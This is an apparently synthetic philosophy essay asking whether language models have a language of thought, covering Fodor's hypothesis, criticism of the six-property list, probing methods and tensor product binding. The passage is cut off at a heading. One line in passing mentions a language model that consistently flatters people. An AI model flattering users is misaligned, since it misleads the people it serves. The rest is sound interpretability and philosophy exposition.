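# Do Language Models Have a Language of Thought?

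## What is a language of thought, and where in a language model would one look for it?

The language of thought hypothesis is the proposal that thinking takes place in a system of inner representations structured like sentences. These representations are made of parts that have their own meanings and combine according to rules. Philosophers often call this inner language Mentalese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham gave the idea its first systematic treatment around 1323, and interest in it faded in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, and most of the modern debate goes back to that book. The debate now extends to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models take in and produce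 sentences, which raises the question of whether they also use something like sentences in the processing between input and output.

Fodor's language of thought, Mentalese, is an inner system of representation that most resembles the notations of formal logic and the machine code of a computer. It is not a natural language such as Spanish or Haitian Creole, the examples given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Someone who reports thinking in Turkish at home and in English at the office is therefore not describing Mentalese. Part of Fodor's case was that a child must already have an inner language in order to learn a spoken one, so the spoken one can't be the inner one. Introspection doesn't reveal Mentalese either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* distinguishes the words and images we are aware of from the representations that the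 brain processes beneath them. The philosopher Georges Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, allows that people who claim not to think in words could have such a language, and so could chimpanzees.

Some people believe that humans do think in natural language. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) traces one influential version of this view to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that speech becomes a vehicle of thought once a child has learned it and turned it inward. This is a serious position, but it is different from Fodor's, and evidence for it is not automatically evidence for his.

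### Fodor's hypothesis

Fodor proposed that thinking is computation over inner sentences. Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, describes beliefs, preferences and expectations as computational relations to sentences in the brain. To believe that whales are mammals is to have an inner sentence with that meaning in a position where it can serve as a premise and help steer action. Philosophers jokingly call this position the "belief box". To hope for something is to have a sentence in a different box. Thinking is a chain of events in which some sentences cause others. For example, *whales are mammals* and *Moby Dick is a whale* together cause *Moby Dick is a mammal*.

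What makes the causing work is syntax, the way the parts of a sentence fit together. Suppose the inner sentence has the form "P and Q". A mechanical operation can detach the first half and leave P, and it can do so whether P is about whales or about the price of bread. Logicians had shown that rules of this sort, which respond only to the shapes of symbols, never lead from true premises to a false conclusion if one chooses the rules well. Alan Turing had shown that a machine can follow such rules. Fodor put the two results together and had an answer to a question that had troubled philosophers since Descartes, namely how a merely physical thing could reason. (Critics have complained ever since that the answer leaves meaning with nothing to do, because shape does all the pushing.)

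Behaviour alone is a poor guide to which representations a system contains, if any. In a review of Fodor's book, Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, the designer of a rival program complained, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict how the program would play, but no line of the program had that meaning. Fodor replied that a system's rules can be implicit in how it operates. Only the representations that the rules work on, and any rules the system actually consults, have to be explicit. Similarly, a language model that consistently flatters people need not contain an inner sentence that means "flattery is good".

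In 1975, Fodor's main argument for a language of thought was that the only remotely plausible models of the mind were computational, and that computation needs a medium of representation. "Remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all," he wrote. This argument lost some of its force in the 1980s, when researchers began to model the mind with neural networks that made no obvious use of sentences. Defenders of the language of thought then relied more on two other arguments, both of which start from something that human thought can do.

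### Productivity and systematicity

Productivity is the capacity to have indefinitely many thoughts. Someone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter's daughter, and the series has no obvious end. A brain is finite, so it can't hold a separate symbol for each thought. But it could hold a modest number of symbols along with rules for combining them, and the rules could be applied again to the results. Noam Chomsky had explained in a similar way how a spoken language can have endlessly many sentences, and Fodor applied the explanation to thought.

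The argument is weakest at the word "indefinitely". Nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts, so a critic can dismiss the unbounded capacity as an idealisation that needs no explanation. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading advocates of neural networks, argued roughly this, pointing out that people struggle to understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that limited memory explains such cases, since people easily understand "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". They still preferred not to rely on an unbounded capacity, and offered another argument that doesn't assume one.

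The argument from systematicity starts from the fact that anyone who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, asked their readers to imagine learning English by memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone who learned this way could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers who can say that John loves the girl can always say that the girl loves John. This is easy to explain if sentences have parts, because the second sentence uses the same parts and pattern as the first. If sentences had no parts, understanding one would no more guarantee understanding the other than understanding "rabbit" guarantees understanding "tree". They argued that the same holds for thoughts.

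I would be too quick to take these as proofs, and their defenders mostly don't.

Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, and both start from facts about people that we know largely from what people say and notice in themselves. It is unclear whether the same facts hold for a language model, because a model that handles both "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John" may have been trained on many examples of each. Fodor and Pylyshyn directed their argument against neural networks, and whether it succeeds is still in dispute.

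### Representation, format, compositionality

In the philosophers' sense, a representation is an inner item that stands for something, or is true or false of something. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely, for almost any pattern of activity that correlates with something in the input. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the stricter sense requires that the item reliably carry information about what it represents, and that the system use that information in a way that suits its content. It must also be possible for the item to misrepresent. If both flies and bees trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, a crude theory would imply that the state means "fly or bee", so the frog could never be wrong. The usual remedy is to appeal to the state's function, which depends on evolution in an animal and on training in a neural network.

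The format of a representation is how it is built, as distinct from what it represents. The phrase "a red dog" and a painting of a red dog can represent the same animal. If you delete the word "red", the phrase still represents a dog, but you can't remove the red paint from the painting without also removing the dog's shape, because the same paint represents both color and shape.

Compositionality means that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. These parts are called constituents, and they have meanings of their own and can appear in other combinations. In "the candidate from Trenton has a toupee", the phrase "has a toupee" is a constituent, but "Trenton has" is not. Maps are arguably compositional too, but they are not much like sentences, since the negation of a map is not another map. So a compositional system may still not be a language,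 and how much more it needs is disputed. Fodor accepted that images could exist alongside Mentalese, so finding some picture-like or map-like representations in a system would not have troubled him.

### One sentence through a transformer

A language model is a neural network, usually of a design called the transformer. The network is a long series of calculations whose results depend on numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting how a text continues. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", to agree with "keys", even though the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet".

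The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. These five words are common enough that each will usually be one token. Every token in the vocabulary has its own starting list of numbers, so "keys" starts with the same list here as it would in a sentence about pianos. From then on the model holds one list, called an activation vector, for each token position. In a large model, each vector is several thousand numbers long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer revises every vector.

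Attention, the step that moves information between positions, does much of the revising. At "cabinet", a layer calculates how relevant each token so far is, mixes information from those positions in proportion to their relevance, and adds the result to the vector. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and a head can specialise, for instance in connecting verbs with their subjects or pronouns with the nouns they refer to. A further step then transforms each vector separately. By the upper layers, the vector at "cabinet" no longer represents just a piece of furniture. It also contains information from "keys", which matters because the model uses this last vector to predict the next word.

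The final step turns that vector into word scores. Call the vector *h*. The model has a list of numbers *u* for every token in its vocabulary, and the score of a token is the dot product of its *u* with *h*: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(*u* · *h*) ÷ the sum of exp(*u* · *h*) over the whole vocabulary

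If "are" scores 2 points more than "is", it is about 7.4 times as probable. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure with six tokens instead of five.

This description doesn't include inner sentences, but that doesn't rule them out. Predicting tokens is the objective that shaped the network, and it doesn't fully describe what the network learned to do to meet that objective. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a model can't have inner sentences because all it does is predict tokens. Finding out whether the vectors have anything like constituents requires examining a trained model.

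### Three instruments

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from activation vectors. For example, they might run a model on thousands of sentences, collect the vectors from a single layer, and train the probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain that information, though the model may not use it.

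Researchers use causal interventions to test whether a model uses the information in its vectors. They edit the vectors while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner report that Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that erasing information about grammatical number made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. A more delicate test starts with a case where the model puts a plural verb after a singular subject and a probe classifies the vector as plural. If shifting the vector towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is decent evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject, which a correlation alone could not show.

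The logit lens is a probe that needs no training. It puts the vector from a middle layer into the final scoring step in place of *h* and shows which words would score highest if the model stopped there. The output is always a ranking of words, whatever the vector contains, so a list of English words from layer 20 does not establish that layer 20 works in English, or in words at all.

### Where to look

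The broadest place to look for a language of thought is the activation vectors taken as a whole. The model's layers compute over these vectors, much as thought operates over Mentalese in Fodor's theory, and the vectors need not correspond to any words. If they have sentence-like structure, nobody can see it just by looking at the numbers.

A smaller candidate is the part of the activation vectors tied to words the model could say. The scoring step gives each token a direction, and the larger a vector's component in the direction for "cabinet", the higher "cabinet" scores. A vector in a middle layer can point partly towards a word that never appears in the output. Perhaps a model uses these word directions to represent its unspoken concepts.

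Another place to look is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. Its sentences can be read directly, without a probe. The text also feeds back into the computation, since every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. It is uncertain how much of the model's thinking depends on this text. If much of it does, the text resembles Vygotsky's inner speech more than anything Fodor described.

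The weights are a poorer candidate. They must store what the model has learned, but they stay fixed during a conversation and determine how the vectors change. This makes them more like Fodor's implicit rules than like the sentences those rules operate on.

Two separate questions apply to each of these places. One is whether the format is sentence-like, with constituents that keep their meaning and combine by rules. The other is whether a particular natural language dominates inside, so that a model answering a Turkish question in Turkish passes through something like English on the way. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the other. A layer could represent the English words "cats", "chase" and "dogs" without representing who is chasing whom. Another model might have one place for the chaser and another for the chased, and fill them with codes that match no word in any natural language. Fodor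 would have recognised those codes as Mentalese, even though a logit lens might decode them as gibberish.

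## What must inner representations have to count as a language?

A language of thought needs more than structured mental representations, since maps and mental images have structure too, though Fodor and Pylyshyn often wrote as if structure were enough. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) proposed a more demanding list of six properties. They looked for these properties in research on vision, infants, animals and snap judgments, which they chose because a language of thought seemed least likely there. Their article appeared with 30 commentaries, several of them hostile, and a reply.

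A system can be more or less language-like depending on how many of the six properties it has. They are not strict requirements, and other formats may share some of them. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the properties tend to occur together, so finding two or three in a system makes the others more likely. Their list leaves out systematicity and productivity, which were central to the older debate, because they count these as good evidence for a language of thought but not as part of what it is. A system could therefore have a modest inner language even if it can't embed one thought inside another without limit.

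### The six properties, and their signs in a network

A representation has discrete constituents if its parts can be added or removed separately, as "red" can in "a red dog". Human visual memory seems to work this way for some features: people can forget whether a book was open and still remember its colour. If a network had this property, researchers could edit an activation vector to remove "red" and leave "dog" intact, whereas without it, removing "red" would always damage the representation of "dog" too. A language model's input layer has discrete constituents almost trivially, because each token has its own vector. It is much less clear whether the model still has them twenty layers later, after attention has mixed information across positions.

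Role-filler independence means that a role stays the same whoever fills it, and a filler stays the same whatever its role. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" involve the same two people and the same role of lover, but a different person fills that role in each. This property requires more than discrete constituents, because an unordered set of JOHN, MARY and LOVES has separate parts but no roles. One could test a network for it by training a probe to find the lover in sentences about John and Mary, then trying the probe on sentences about surgeons and plumbers. If the probe still works, the code for the role doesn't depend on the people. A network might instead have one code for John-who-loves and an unrelated one for John-who-is-loved, in which case it could answer the same questions correctly without having role-filler independence.

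In a predicate-argument structure, such as "John smokes", a predicate applies to an argument and the result is true or false. A picture of John can be more or less accurate, but it isn't true or false in the same way. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues insist that the structure must be in the representation itself, since a single unit that switches on whenever John smokes could express that fact without it. They also describe a stricter test, which is to distinguish "That spherical object is red" from "That red object is spherical". Both sentences attach the same two features to the same object, but the first uses shape to pick out the object and asserts its color, while the second does the reverse. A network that only bundled features with objects would be in the same state after both.

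The logical operators are NOT, AND, OR and IF, and each should do the same job whatever it attaches to. With them, a system can infer "B" from "A or B" and "not A". To find NOT in a network, one would look for a single change to the vectors that negates any statement, whether "the door is open" or "Mary smokes". A network that had only learned "not open" as a synonym of "closed", along with thousands of similar pairs, would lack NOT but still get most everyday questions right.

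Behaviour that looks like logical reasoning can have a simpler explanation. When an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups and shows that the first is empty, many animals reach for the second, as if reasoning with OR and NOT. But an animal might just have two unconnected guesses, "maybe in A" and "maybe in B", and drop the first. To test for this, the psychologists Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey used four cups in two pairs, with one reward in each pair. Once one cup is shown to be empty, its partner must hold a reward, while either cup in the other pair might be empty. Children of two and a half, who pass the two-cup test, fail this one. In a modified version, a grey parrot named Griffin chose the cup certain to hold a reward on nearly every trial, where guessing would have succeeded 33% of the time. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of real disjunction without language.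 Carey, in a commentary, still doubts that animals make logical inferences at all.

A representation is inferentially promiscuous if it can be used in many different inferences, automatically and without help from a spoken language. Suppose a language model has read that Ana lives in Lisbon. If it uses the same inner state to work out her country, time zone and probable language, that state is promiscuous. If editing the state changes the model's answer to "Where does Ana live?" but not its answer about her time zone, the model has stored the fact separately for different uses.

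Abstract content leaves out sensory detail. A symbol for bottles, for example, need not specify a particular shape or colour. Bumblebees that had touched an object only in the dark could later recognise it in the light, which suggests that they represent shape in a way that is not specific to touch or sight. A language model would show something comparable if the same internal state appeared for the word "bottle", a description that avoids the word, and the Turkish *şişe*. If its states depended on spelling or nearby words instead, their content would not be abstract in this sense.

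Piccinini objects that four of these properties do little to distinguish languages from other formats. A row of pictograms has discrete constituents, and any format can figure in inferences if the system around it is flexible enough. Role-filler independence and abstract content occur in systems that nobody would call languages. The other two properties, predicate-argument structure and logical operators, are ambiguous. For example, tracking an object while its colour changes requires some way of linking colours to objects, but not a subject and a predicate. He thinks a system could have all six properties, as the list defines them, and still not be language-like. At minimum, he requires that some constituents serve as subjects and others as predicates, that the two combine into simple sentences, and that simple sentences combine into complex ones.

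### Four versions of the hypothesis

Piccinini also distinguishes four claims that usually share one name. Representational LOT (for "language of thought") is only the claim that some cognitive states represent things in a language-like way, which was Ockham's view. Computational LOT adds that the system processes those states by computation of any kind. Classical LOT, which Fodor defended, adds that the representations and computations are digital. Nonclassical LOT is the version of computational LOT in which the computation is not digital.

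In the strict sense of "digital" used here, digits belong to a finite number of types that the system can reliably tell apart, they don't come in degrees, and they have a clear order. Printed letters qualify. Not every digital format is language-like (a digital photograph isn't), and Piccinini gives cursive handwriting as an example of a language-like format that isn't digital.

The brain resembles a digital device in one respect, since a neuron either fires or doesn't. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled neurons as logical devices on this basis in 1943, and their model probably did more than any other to inspire the Classical version. But Piccinini argues that the important features of a neuron's signals are how often and exactly when they occur, and both vary by degree. The signals don't fall into fixed time slots or line up into strings. The voltages in ordinary computers are messy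 too, but engineers use precise clocks, exact wiring and elaborate control circuits to make them behave like digits. Nobody has found similar mechanisms in nervous systems.

Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's paper objected that the digital system might exist at a higher level, just as a spreadsheet runs on electronics that contain no rows or columns. Piccinini answers that a computer can run such a virtual machine only because it already has digital memory, addresses and control, which the brain seems to lack. His answer is convincing for virtual machines in the engineer's sense, but large populations of neurons might still settle into discrete, word-like states. Piccinini can point to evidence that their activity stays graded, which makes such states unlikely but not impossible.

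Piccinini also classifies language models as Nonclassical, because they encode information as values on continuous scales and process it by operations such as matrix multiplication. They run on digital chips, but the chip's digits encode the numbers in the vectors, not the words of an inner language. Tokens come from a finite vocabulary and stand in a strict order, so the text that a model writes is digital by his definition even if the processing that produces each token is not. He says that language models directly confirm the Representational and Computational versions "to the extent" that they process language through states that mirror linguistic structure. Only experiments on trained models can settle how far they do this.

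The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar distinction in a commentary on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues. Chalmers accepts that thought involves structured representations, but rejects Fodor's stronger claim that their smallest meaningful parts are also the smallest units of computation. In most neural networks, computation takes place among units that mean little or nothing on their own. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues replied that combining representations is itself a computation, so evidence for the six properties is evidence for computation over inner sentences, whether or not smaller units carry it out. The reply is fair, but the claim it supports is weaker than Fodor's, and Chalmers could accept most of it.

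### Thoughts as small programs

Fodor's examples of reasoning were mostly deductions, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Most actual thinking is less certain. The probabilistic language of thought, a family of models from computational psychology, combines inner sentences with degrees of belief. These models use rules to combine primitive concepts into complex ones that resemble short computer programs. For example, if a "wudsy" is the tallest object that is blue or green, the corresponding program picks out the blue or green objects, compares their heights and returns the tallest.

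To learn a concept is then to find a program that fits the examples. The models weigh the candidates by Bayes' rule:

P(program | examples) ∝ P(examples | program) × P(program)

The last term is the program's probability before any examples come in, and it is usually higher for shorter programs. The term before it measures how well the program predicts the examples, with some allowance for error. For example, a simpler word might mean either "blue" or "blue or green". If each extra symbol halves a program's starting probability, "blue", with one symbol, starts with a 4 to 1 advantage over "blue or green", which has three. If labels are right 90% of the time, a green object with the label is nine times as probable under the longer program. One such object shifts the odds to 9 to 4 in favour of "blue or green", and a second shifts them to about 20 to 1.

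In 2016, Piantadosi and colleagues tested models of this sort in an experiment that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues rely on. They taught people concepts with a logical structure and compared the course of learning with the predictions of several models. Models that only measured similarity to earlier examples did badly. Models that built everything out of a single logical connective did better, those with the full set of connectives, including AND, OR and NOT, did better still, and those that also had quantifiers such as "all" and "some" did best. Similarly, in work on geometry, people took longer to memorise and recognise shapes whose shortest description in a small geometrical language was longer.

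Griffiths, Kumar and McCoy warned, in another commentary on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, that the success of a Bayesian model doesn't show that people have such programs in their heads. A Bayesian model describes which conclusions someone draws, and very different machinery can draw the same ones. For instance, one system might list many possible straight lines and update the probability of each as data arrive. A small neural network that adjusts its weights for a few steps can give matching answers without listing any lines. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that a model's success doesn't establish the format of mental representations, and say their case rests on hundreds of experiments instead. Piccinini adds that full Bayesian inference over such programs would take more resources than a brain has, so brains could at best approximate it, perhaps by nondigital means.

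A language of thought could also be hard to detect because it works together with other systems. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues give the example of the inner sentence BEAT(ALICE, BART, TUG-OF-WAR) in *Neither Neural Networks nor the Language of Thought*. Most people who learn that Alice beat Bart at tug-of-war infer that Alice is stronger and that they weren't flying at the time, though neither follows logically. On this proposal, the sentence acts as a filter on a model of the world. The thinker considers the situations in which Alice wins and weighs them by how probable they were to begin with. The sentence may be crisp, but the resulting behaviour is a matter of degree. So a language model's fuzzy, probabilistic behaviour is not by itself evidence against crisp structure inside it.

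### Footprints and the bear

In a commentary called *Properties of LoTs: The footprints or the bear itself?*, Sam McGrath and three colleagues ask Quilty-Dunn and colleagues whether a system with all six properties has a language of thought or only the symptoms of one. If the properties are diagnostic, the language of thought is some underlying mechanism that produces them, as a bear leaves footprints. Similarly, shared genes explain why the typical traits of a biological species occur together. If the properties are constitutive, having them is all there is to having a language of thought.

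The choice matters for neural networks. A network with every property would have a language of thought on the constitutive reading, but on the diagnostic reading it might not, because something else could have produced the properties. McGrath and colleagues complained that the target article treats networks as rivals to the language of thought in some places and as possible implementations of it in others. They also pointed out that the properties overlap. Predicate-argument structure already seems to require discrete constituents and role-filler independence, so finding all three together is less of a coincidence than it sounds.

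Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery raised a related objection. A language of thought would very probably produce the six properties, but having them doesn't imply having a language of thought, just as wet pavement doesn't imply rain. They also noted that none of the cases in the article shows all six. The representations people use to track objects visually show four, the most of any case, and the research on unconscious social attitudes shows three. They thought that BERT, an early language model, seemed to show at least two in its outputs.

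In their reply, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues challenged the critics to name the rival format in each case and show that it explains the data better. They argued that their evidence could have turned out differently. For example, colour and shape might have faded from visual memory together, as earlier researchers believed, which would have counted against separate constituents. They told McGrath and colleagues that they are "indeed unsure". Their working hypothesis is that the properties are diagnostic and that some deeper mechanism ties them together, though in "dark moods" they suspect that recursion is the true core. They allow that a deep network might have the properties without the mechanism, in which case it would be language-like but not the same kind of thing.

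The diagnostic reading is untestable for now because nobody has said what the mechanism is, whereas the constitutive reading gives experimenters something to look for. The challenge to name a rival format is also much easier to meet for a language model than for a brain, because everyone agrees that the model's format is vectors of numbers. Whether those vectors also amount to sentences is still an open question.

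### Do people meet the standard?

The psychologist Gary Lupyan argued in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023) that human thought itself fits three of the six properties badly. People's grasp of even well-defined concepts such as "odd", "even" and "triangle" is fuzzy and shifts with context, whereas discrete constituents should produce precise concepts. Language may also be less neatly divided than literate people assume, since children can count the words in a spoken sentence only if they can read.

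On role-filler independence, Lupyan cites an experiment in which people had to sort scenes by who was acting and who was acted on. About 40% never found the rule in the time allowed. The rest applied it more readily to typical agents than to unusual ones, which is odd if the role of agent is the same whoever fills it. As for logical operators, children under about five have great trouble learning categories defined by even the simplest logical rules. Adults struggle with "one or the other but not both", and they do better on simple rules when the features are easy to name. Lupyan also notes that Piantadosi's learners were adults, and that Piantadosi later argued that people could learn AND and OR rather than having them built in.

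The reply by Quilty-Dunn and colleagues addresses only the last of these three properties. They agree that people reason badly, but argue that the cause is often how the mind stores and revises beliefs, not the format of the beliefs, so errors alone don't refute a format. They add that the operators of thought needn't match those of formal logic. This defence works less well for the findings about roles. If people treat some agents as better agents than others, the simplest explanation is that their representation of the role depends partly on what fills it.

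A language model whose roles shift a little with their fillers would fall short of the six properties as written, but if Lupyan is right, it might not fall short of people. Researchers who find imperfect structure in a model therefore have to say whether they are comparing it with the six properties or with people.

### What people mean when they say it of a language model

In recent discussion, "language of thought" refers to at least three different claims about language models, and refuting each one would take a different result.

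The claim closest to Fodor's is that the model's activation vectors have a sentence-like format, with constituents that fill roles and combine by rules. It would be false if researchers could find no way to change who did what to whom without disturbing the rest of the sentence, or if every code for a role worked only for the words used to find it. Refuting the claim would take repeated failure across layers and methods, along with a better account of how the model gets its answers. One failed probe would not be enough, since the structure might be elsewhere or in a form the probe can't detect.

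Others mean that the model has a space of concepts shared across languages, so that "small" and the French *petit* lead to much the same inner state. This would be false if the two states were no more alike than those of unrelated words. It would also be doubtful if researchers replaced the state for "small" in a French sentence with the state for "large" from an English one, and the French answer didn't change to match. If the claim is true, it supports abstract content and perhaps discrete constituents. It does not establish a language, because the model could have shared concepts without any structure to mark who is chasing whom.

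The third claim concerns the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This text is clearly in a language, but the model may not be thinking in it. If the model gave the same answers after researchers deleted the text, changed its crucial steps or replaced it with filler, the text would be a by-product and the thinking would be happening elsewhere.

### What it cannot mean

Researchers looking for a language of thought in a language model have to work out what the parts of a vector are before they can say what any of them mean, because no layer contains written text to decipher. A tool such as the logit lens prints English words, but those words don't show what the vector's parts are.

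The phrase also cannot mean an innate code, at least for a trained network. Fodor thought that the basic vocabulary of Mentalese was inborn, but a language model's weights ordinarily start out random. Its designers fix the token vocabulary and how attention works, which may make some codes easier to learn than others, but any inner language is still a product of training. This is not an objection to the hypothesis as its current defenders state it, since Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expressly make no claim that the concepts of thought are innate, and Piccinini stays neutral.

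To count as a language of thought, representations need parts that stand for parts of what they mean, so it isn't enough that a probe can decode them. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues give the example of a lantern that, in the right system of signals, means that the British are approaching the shore of Massachusetts. Anyone who knows the code can read the whole sentence from the lantern, including its subject, verb and object, but no part of the lantern stands for the British or for the shore. Similarly, a probe might recover "John loves Mary" from an activation vector that has no separate parts for John, loving or Mary.

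## How can a list of numbers hold a sentence?

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, in effect, that connectionism, the project of modelling the mind with neural networks, offers no alternative to the language of thought. They held that a network can't explain systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, if its representations have no constituents. If they do have constituents, and the network's processing depends on them, then it explains systematicity exactly as the language of thought does, and the network is only the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

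Connectionists wanted to escape both horns of the dilemma because most of them were proposing a new theory of the human mind. But for someone asking whether a language model has a language of thought, the second horn is one possible answer, since a model whose vectors implement the right kind of symbol system does have one.

### What counts as a part

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained what they meant by constituents by comparing two machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The first is a small network in which one node stands for "A and B" and another stands for "A", and exciting the first node excites the second. The second machine writes symbols on a tape and applies a rule that derives P from "P and Q". The symbol "A" on the tape is physically part of the symbol "A and B", but in the network only the label the designer wrote beside the node has parts. Swapping the labels would not change how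 the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the second machine does.

A part of a representation is a constituent only if it has a meaning of its own. A pattern of activity across a thousand units has a thousand parts, but a single unit's activity may mean nothing on its own. So spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it constituents, and we can't tell from the length of a language model's activation vectors whether they have sentence-like structure.

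Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't object to networks as implementations. They compared this to geology, where people who model molecules don't claim to have done away with rocks and rivers. They also considered a compromise in which mental representations have structure but the mind still moves between them by association. They thought this gave up the main benefit of structure, and they knew of no serious proposal for putting constituents into a connectionist network.

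### The binding problem

If a network represents a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1) + (1, 2), which is also (4, 3). Including the verb wouldn't help, since it would add the same amount to both.

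*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same thing would happen to 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or to "If P, then Q" and "If Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. They first raised it about brains, which must keep track of which features belong to which object when several objects are in view.

A transformer may still face the problem even though it holds a separate vector for each token, because attention mixes information across positions. The vector at the end of "cats chase dogs" may have to represent the whole event, and then it needs some way to distinguish the chaser from the chased.

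One remedy is to use separate vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. Geoffrey Hinton and other connectionists suggested something similar in the 1980s, and Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked it on two grounds. The first is that if "Mary-subject" and "Mary-object" are both basic features, they have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels. A system could have one without the other, so systematicity would be a coincidence.

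Their other complaint was that this scheme would need too many features. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally has the features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same features. To tell the two apart, you would need a feature for being the agent of a loving of Mary, another for being the agent of a hating of Sally, and so on, and you would end up with about as many basic features as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller once estimated that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

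### Multiplying words by roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a better remedy, which is to give each role a vector too, and to bind a filler to its role by multiplication. Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, published in 1990, called the result a tensor product representation. The code for a whole structure is a sum over its constituents:

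code = sum of (filler ⊗ role)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. If we write the filler as a column and the role as a row, the products form a grid, or matrix. In a network, each entry could be the activity of one unit.

Let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role be (−0.8, 0.6). Binding cats to the subject role gives a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). The first row is 1 times the role and the second is 2 times the role, because cats is (1, 2). Binding dogs to the object role gives rows (−2.4, 1.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Adding the two matrices entry by entry gives the code for "cats chase dogs":

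(−1.8, 2.6)
(0.4, 2.2)

Multiplying this matrix by the subject vector shows who is chasing. The first row gives −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Smolensky calls this step unbinding. In the reversed sentence, dogs is bound to the subject role and cats to the object role, so the matrix and the result of unbinding change, but the plain sum of the word vectors stays the same.

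| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Words simply added | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Tensor product code, by rows | (−1.8, 2.6) and (0.4, 2.2) | (1, 3) and (−1, 2) |
| Code times subject vector | (1, 2) = cats | (3, 1) = dogs |
| Code times object vector | (3, 1) = dogs | (1, 2) = cats |

Unbinding works here because the dot product of the subject vector with itself is 1 and its dot product with the object vector is 0. Multiplying by the subject vector therefore keeps the vector for cats and cancels the vector for dogs. Even when the role vectors aren't perpendicular, some multiplier recovers each filler exactly as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two numbers per role allow only two independent roles, so adding a role for the verb would require a third number in each role vector.

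The grid only makes the code easier to read. The code for "cats chase dogs" can also be written as the list (−1.8, 2.6, 0.4, 2.2), which a network can hold as an ordinary vector. McCoy and colleagues also allow this list to be stretched, rotated or shifted, after which the numbers no longer have an obvious pattern. A later layer can undo this step and recover the structure, as long as no information was lost.

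This scheme answers the first of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaints about role-specific features. The codes for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" are now both built from the vector (1, 2), and the code for every subject is built from the vector (0.6, 0.8). A new word needs only one new vector to have a code in every role.

A plain sum of subjects and objects still wouldn't solve the problem about John, Mary, Bill and Sally, because it wouldn't record who loves and who hates. Smolensky's solution was to put roles inside roles. *Bee-ing There* (Tetzlaff 2006), a philosophy dissertation arguing that honeybees have a kind of language of thought, explains how this works for a sentence drawn as a branching tree. All left branches share one role vector, and all right branches share another. The code for a branch, which may already contain bound pairs, can itself be a filler bound to a role higher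 up the tree. John can then be the subject within the first clause, and Bill the subject within the second.

Each level of binding makes the list of numbers much longer. If each word is a list of 100 numbers and each role a list of 20, binding a word to a role takes 2,000 numbers, and binding the result to another role takes 40,000. Deeply nested sentences would soon need more numbers than any real network has. Related schemes, such as Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, compress the products back to a fixed length, which blurs them somewhat. McCoy and colleagues say that all the major schemes of this sort are special cases of a tensor product followed by a suitable linear step. Experiments are needed to show whether trained language models use any of these schemes.

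### Are the parts really there?

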